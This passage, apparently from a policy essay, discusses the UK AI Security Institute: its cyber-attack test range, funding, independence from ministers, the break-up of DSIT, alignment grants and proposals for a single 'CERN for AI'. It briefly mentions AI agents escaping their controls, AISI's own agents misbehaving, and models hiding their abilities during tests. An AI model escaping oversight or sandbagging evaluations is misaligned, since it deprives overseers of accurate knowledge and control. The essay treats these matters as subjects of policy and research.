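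Keeping tests hard enough for new models also looks difficult. Twelve runs would cost about $2,000 at the median price, but AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the network. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Now that the newest models always get in, AISI can compare them only by speed and cost until it builds a harder test. It plans a new version that will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do once inside.

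### What the extra money buys

The Treasury's October plan for AI gave AISI another £120 million. That is a lot for a testing body, though less than ministers promised in December to spend on British AI chips. More money can pay for more people to build tests, but not for access to a model if its developer refuses to give it.

The government can spend money on its own defences without any company's permission. Koopman reported that the Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their controls. It also provided £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence and £24 million for security in places such as hospitals and schools. After the Zero Energy result, these four items, which total £194 million, look like the safest part of the spending, because better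 defences help against any attacker, whichever model it uses.

A separate £165 million biosecurity programme, which includes £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, will rely partly on the companies that AISI examines. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the programme with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits could be very useful, and they cost the companies less than their face value. But a government that depends on gifts from two developers has a reason to avoid disputes with them.

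### Is the examiner separate enough from the promoter?

AISI has always shared a department with people whose job is to promote AI. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and set up an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives the Taskforce the job of leading AI strategy and realising AI's opportunities for growth, prosperity and public services. The Cabinet Office also took over responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI across the civil service.

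Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair, is also the Taskforce's security adviser. Her previous roles, which she held until the end of September, overlapped more. She was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete had also been an AI adviser, to Rishi Sunak.

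The conflict of interest is less direct than in the contest for Dungeness B, where the Atomic Energy Authority helped to judge its own design. AISI does not build the models it tests, and the state does not own OpenAI or Anthropic. Pressure would more likely come from colleagues in government who want those companies to invest in Britain. A single 2025 agreement between the government and OpenAI covered possible investment, the use of AI in public services and cooperation with AISI. An official negotiating all three might hesitate to publish test results that embarrassed the company during the talks.

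Nobody has shown that this has happened. AISI has published alarming results about American models and an account of its own agents' misbehaviour, which a captured body might have kept quiet. But the Zero Energy result confirmed a rating that OpenAI had already announced. AISI's independence would face a harder test if it found a model to be more dangerous than the developer admitted, while ministers were courting that developer.

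The nuclear inspectors began in much the same position. When Mintech absorbed the Ministry of Power in October 1969, they joined the department that also sponsored the Atomic Energy Authority. They remained in departments responsible for industry or energy until 1975, then moved to the new Health and Safety Executive, which had no role in promoting reactors. An examiner can therefore start inside a department that promotes the industry and leave later. But the inspectors already had legal powers while they were inside, and AISI has no such powers.

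### The case for keeping AISI close

The best argument for AISI's new position is that warnings have to reach someone who can act on them. Few of the officials' doubts about Concorde reached the Cabinet in 1970. The Central Policy Review Staff could later put its own doubts to ministers directly, and AISI has a similar route. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, and the next day they and No 10 both published the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

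The centre of government can also make other departments cooperate. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) explains that the Government Digital Service, which moved public services online after 2011, relied on the Cabinet Office's authority to overrule reluctant departments. Thomas, in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, welcomed a stronger centre and worried only that the changes might not go far enough. If a model can break into a well-defended network, hospitals, tax offices and power companies all need to strengthen their defences, and a small institute outside government would struggle to make them do it.

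Closeness to government may help abroad too. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. Foreign governments and developers may share more with a body that can keep secrets and speak to the prime minister.

These are reasons to give AISI access to the prime minister, but the prime minister's office does not have to control it. Parliament could require AISI by law to report to the prime minister and give it the right to publish its findings without a minister's approval, except for details that would help attackers. Parliament could also fix AISI's budget for several years and protect its director from dismissal over an unwelcome result. AISI could then warn the prime minister's office without depending on that office's goodwill.

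Britain could instead leave AISI as a laboratory and give a separate regulator the power to stop a release. That would keep the decision further from the growth strategy. But a regulator without its own experts and data could not check a developer's claims, just as the Ministry of Power's advisers could not check those made for Dungeness B. The regulator would therefore need a right of access to both AISI's results and the companies' models.

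### What does it cost to break up a department?

AISI moved because Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in 2023. Science and innovation went to the business department, and digital services went to the culture department. AI policy went mainly to the centre of government, although Ball reports that the business department kept a role in AI adoption and the culture department got the government's AI incubator, which builds AI tools for public services. The government argued that technology underlies the whole economy and should not have a separate department. DSIT had lasted a little over three years, compared with six for Mintech, whose work Edward Heath also split up.

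Most of the early reactions were hostile. One peer called the change a "phenomenal waste of time", and another warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. A consultant told Ball he did not expect to get any work done before September or October. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee that oversaw DSIT, thought the change would fragment policy and overload the departments that took it on (Trendall (2026), *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). Her committee had already found that moving the Government Digital Service out of the Cabinet Office in July 2024 had delayed the government's digital plans.

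In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that Burnham was breaking up a sensible department just after it had got through its early difficulties. She also noted that the AI minister's responsibilities are now split between two departments. But DSIT had weaknesses. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed low morale, constant restructuring and too much deference to American technology companies. Times Higher Education's *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster* was more hopeful about the break-up, but accepted that such mergers take years to settle.

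The evidence on the cost of creating a department comes largely from the Institute for Government, a think tank. Its *Creating and dismantling government departments* puts the direct cost at £15 million or more, and adds "a further" cost of up to £34 million that includes lost productivity. Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, reported the same research but treated £34 million as the total. The lost productivity is assumed rather than measured. Dunton explains that the assumption is that a fifth of the staff become a fifth less productive for ten months, which equals 3.3 per cent of a year's work, or about 67 person-years in a department of 2,000.

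Dunlop warned that a reorganisation could cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Civil Service World's *Beef up select committees to prevent "disruptive" Whitehall rejigs* gives past costs of £15 million for the energy and climate department in 2008, more than £30 million for the environment department, and almost £175 million for the Department for Work and Pensions, a far larger department. DSIT was small, so tens of millions seems a better guess, though splitting it three ways could cost more than a simple merger.

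Civil servants who have lived through departmental mergers and splits tend to be sceptical of them. For *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, White and Dunleavy interviewed senior civil servants about three decades of these changes, and concluded that they usually come at short notice and are poorly managed. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, thought the cost of friction "very often does exceed the benefit" (Hallsworth, White and Halpern). Civil servants bear the disruption themselves, which may affect their judgement, but they also see problems that a prime minister does not.

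AISI seems to have come through the upheaval fairly well because it moved as a single unit. It finished Zero Energy and tested three models on it within five months of the announcement. The most visible sign of disruption is only an out-of-date website, which in December still described AISI as part of the department that Burnham had abolished. The change has probably caused more difficulty for the officials who would turn AISI's findings into law, since they now have to agree a position across more departments.

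### Joint research, and who would use it

AISI also pays for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from the British and Canadian governments, charities and companies including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 the fund had £27 million. Alvey was much larger, spending £350 million in 1980s prices.

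The Alignment Project gives grants, mostly between £50,000 and £1 million, to research teams in several countries. Rival developers do not have to agree on who owns what before work starts, so the project avoids one of Alvey's main delays.

An Alvey project that included a company had at least one partner who knew what the company needed. A university team with an alignment grant may lack such a partner, and may develop a method on small models without ever learning whether it works on the largest ones. AISI could ask developers to try out the most promising methods as part of their contribution to the fund. A trial could cost the company little, and the result would help the researchers far more than another small grant.

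Alvey improved research without making British firms more competitive, but alignment research can succeed without a British company to sell the result. If a British-funded method makes an American model safer, British users benefit too. For chips, benefits that went abroad weakened the case for a national subsidy. Patrick Jenkin argued for Alvey on the grounds that no single firm would pay for work its rivals could also use. That argument is therefore stronger for AI safety than it was for computers.

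Developers already pay for some of this research because customers want models that follow instructions. Public money is most useful where the findings could delay a release or embarrass a company, for example by showing that a model hides its abilities during tests. Companies that contribute to the fund should not be able to veto such projects, because they could then steer research towards their own needs, as Alvey's largest firms did.

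AISI can be a customer for safety research. If researchers find a reliable way to detect deception, AISI can use it in its next test without waiting for a company to adopt it. Lord Rothschild wanted government departments to play this role in the 1970s. Insurers could also be customers, as they were for the Fire Research Station, because they pay when things go wrong. AI developers rarely pay for the harm their models do, and the Commons committee includes liability among its ten gaps. Clearer liability would give developers and insurers a financial reason to look for safety methods.

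### Would a single public project be safer?

Some people think governments should go beyond testing and build frontier AI themselves in one shared project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, suggested a version in the Financial Times in April 2023. In his version, researchers would work on the most powerful systems in one highly secure place, the "Island", and governments would ban everyone else from working on them. Two months later the British government appointed him to lead the taskforce that became AISI.

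*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed an international body that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would draw the leading laboratories into one project by 2027 or 2028. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that was close to building human-level AI first. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared Europe's planned AI computing centres with CERN in February 2025, but she was talking about access to computing power rather than safety.

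The safety argument for merging AI developers is that they take fewer precautions when they fear losing a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of this. Each team can go faster by skipping precautions, and the more the winner has skipped, the more likely a disaster becomes. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely in the model, so merging teams should make it less likely.

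A merger gives AI developers only as much time for extra precautions as their lead over the nearest outside rival. Suppose two developers are level and a third is three months behind. If the first two merge, they can spend up to three months on extra precautions before the third catches up. If combining their staff, software and computers takes longer than that, they gain no time for precautions. ICL's new range of computers appeared six years after its merger, and IBM kept developing its own in the meantime.

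AI laboratories can merge faster than that. Google combined its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released the first Gemini models that December. This merger was easier than one between OpenAI and Anthropic would be, because the two groups already shared an owner and the same kind of chips. It did not slow the race, because Google merged the groups to compete better.

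Aircraft manufacturing offers a more serious warning, that pressure from even one competitor can contribute to fatal accidents. In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large airliners, leaving Airbus as its only competitor. In 2011 it chose to update the old 737 rather than design a new aircraft, because it was about to lose a large order to Airbus. Two of the updated aircraft, the 737 MAX, crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people. A congressional investigation listed pressure to compete with Airbus among the causes.

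Public ownership doesn't remove this pressure either. The reactor at Windscale belonged to the state and had no domestic competitor, but its operators were hurrying to make material for a British hydrogen bomb before an expected ban on tests. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany to build an atomic bomb. By late 1944 its leaders had good evidence that Germany had no bomb, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had come from Liverpool, was the only scientist to resign for that reason.

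A merger could end the race only if it included every developer near the frontier, or if governments stopped the others. Either would require an agreement between the United States and China, with a way to check that neither was cheating. Britain could encourage such an agreement but could not merge companies in California or Hangzhou. With one in place, a limit on training or release might achieve much of the same benefit without a merger.

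A single project would also concentrate power. *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and colleagues, leans against merging the Western efforts, mainly for this reason. A merged project would have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and the government running it would find it hard to let AISI call the project unsafe. Britain's atomic programme had this problem, and the law kept independent inspectors off the Atomic Energy Authority's sites for thirty years.

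CERN is a poor template for building frontier AI, because it has no commercial rivals, publishes its results, and spends a little over £1 billion a year, about what it costs to train one advanced model. It is a better template for testing, because several countries could share the cost of difficult tests like Zero Energy, and a developer could show its model once to a joint team instead of to each government in turn. Members would have to trust each other with details that could help an attacker, so the group would probably have to start with close allies. The group's founding agreement should also say how a member can leave, which the Concorde treaty did not.
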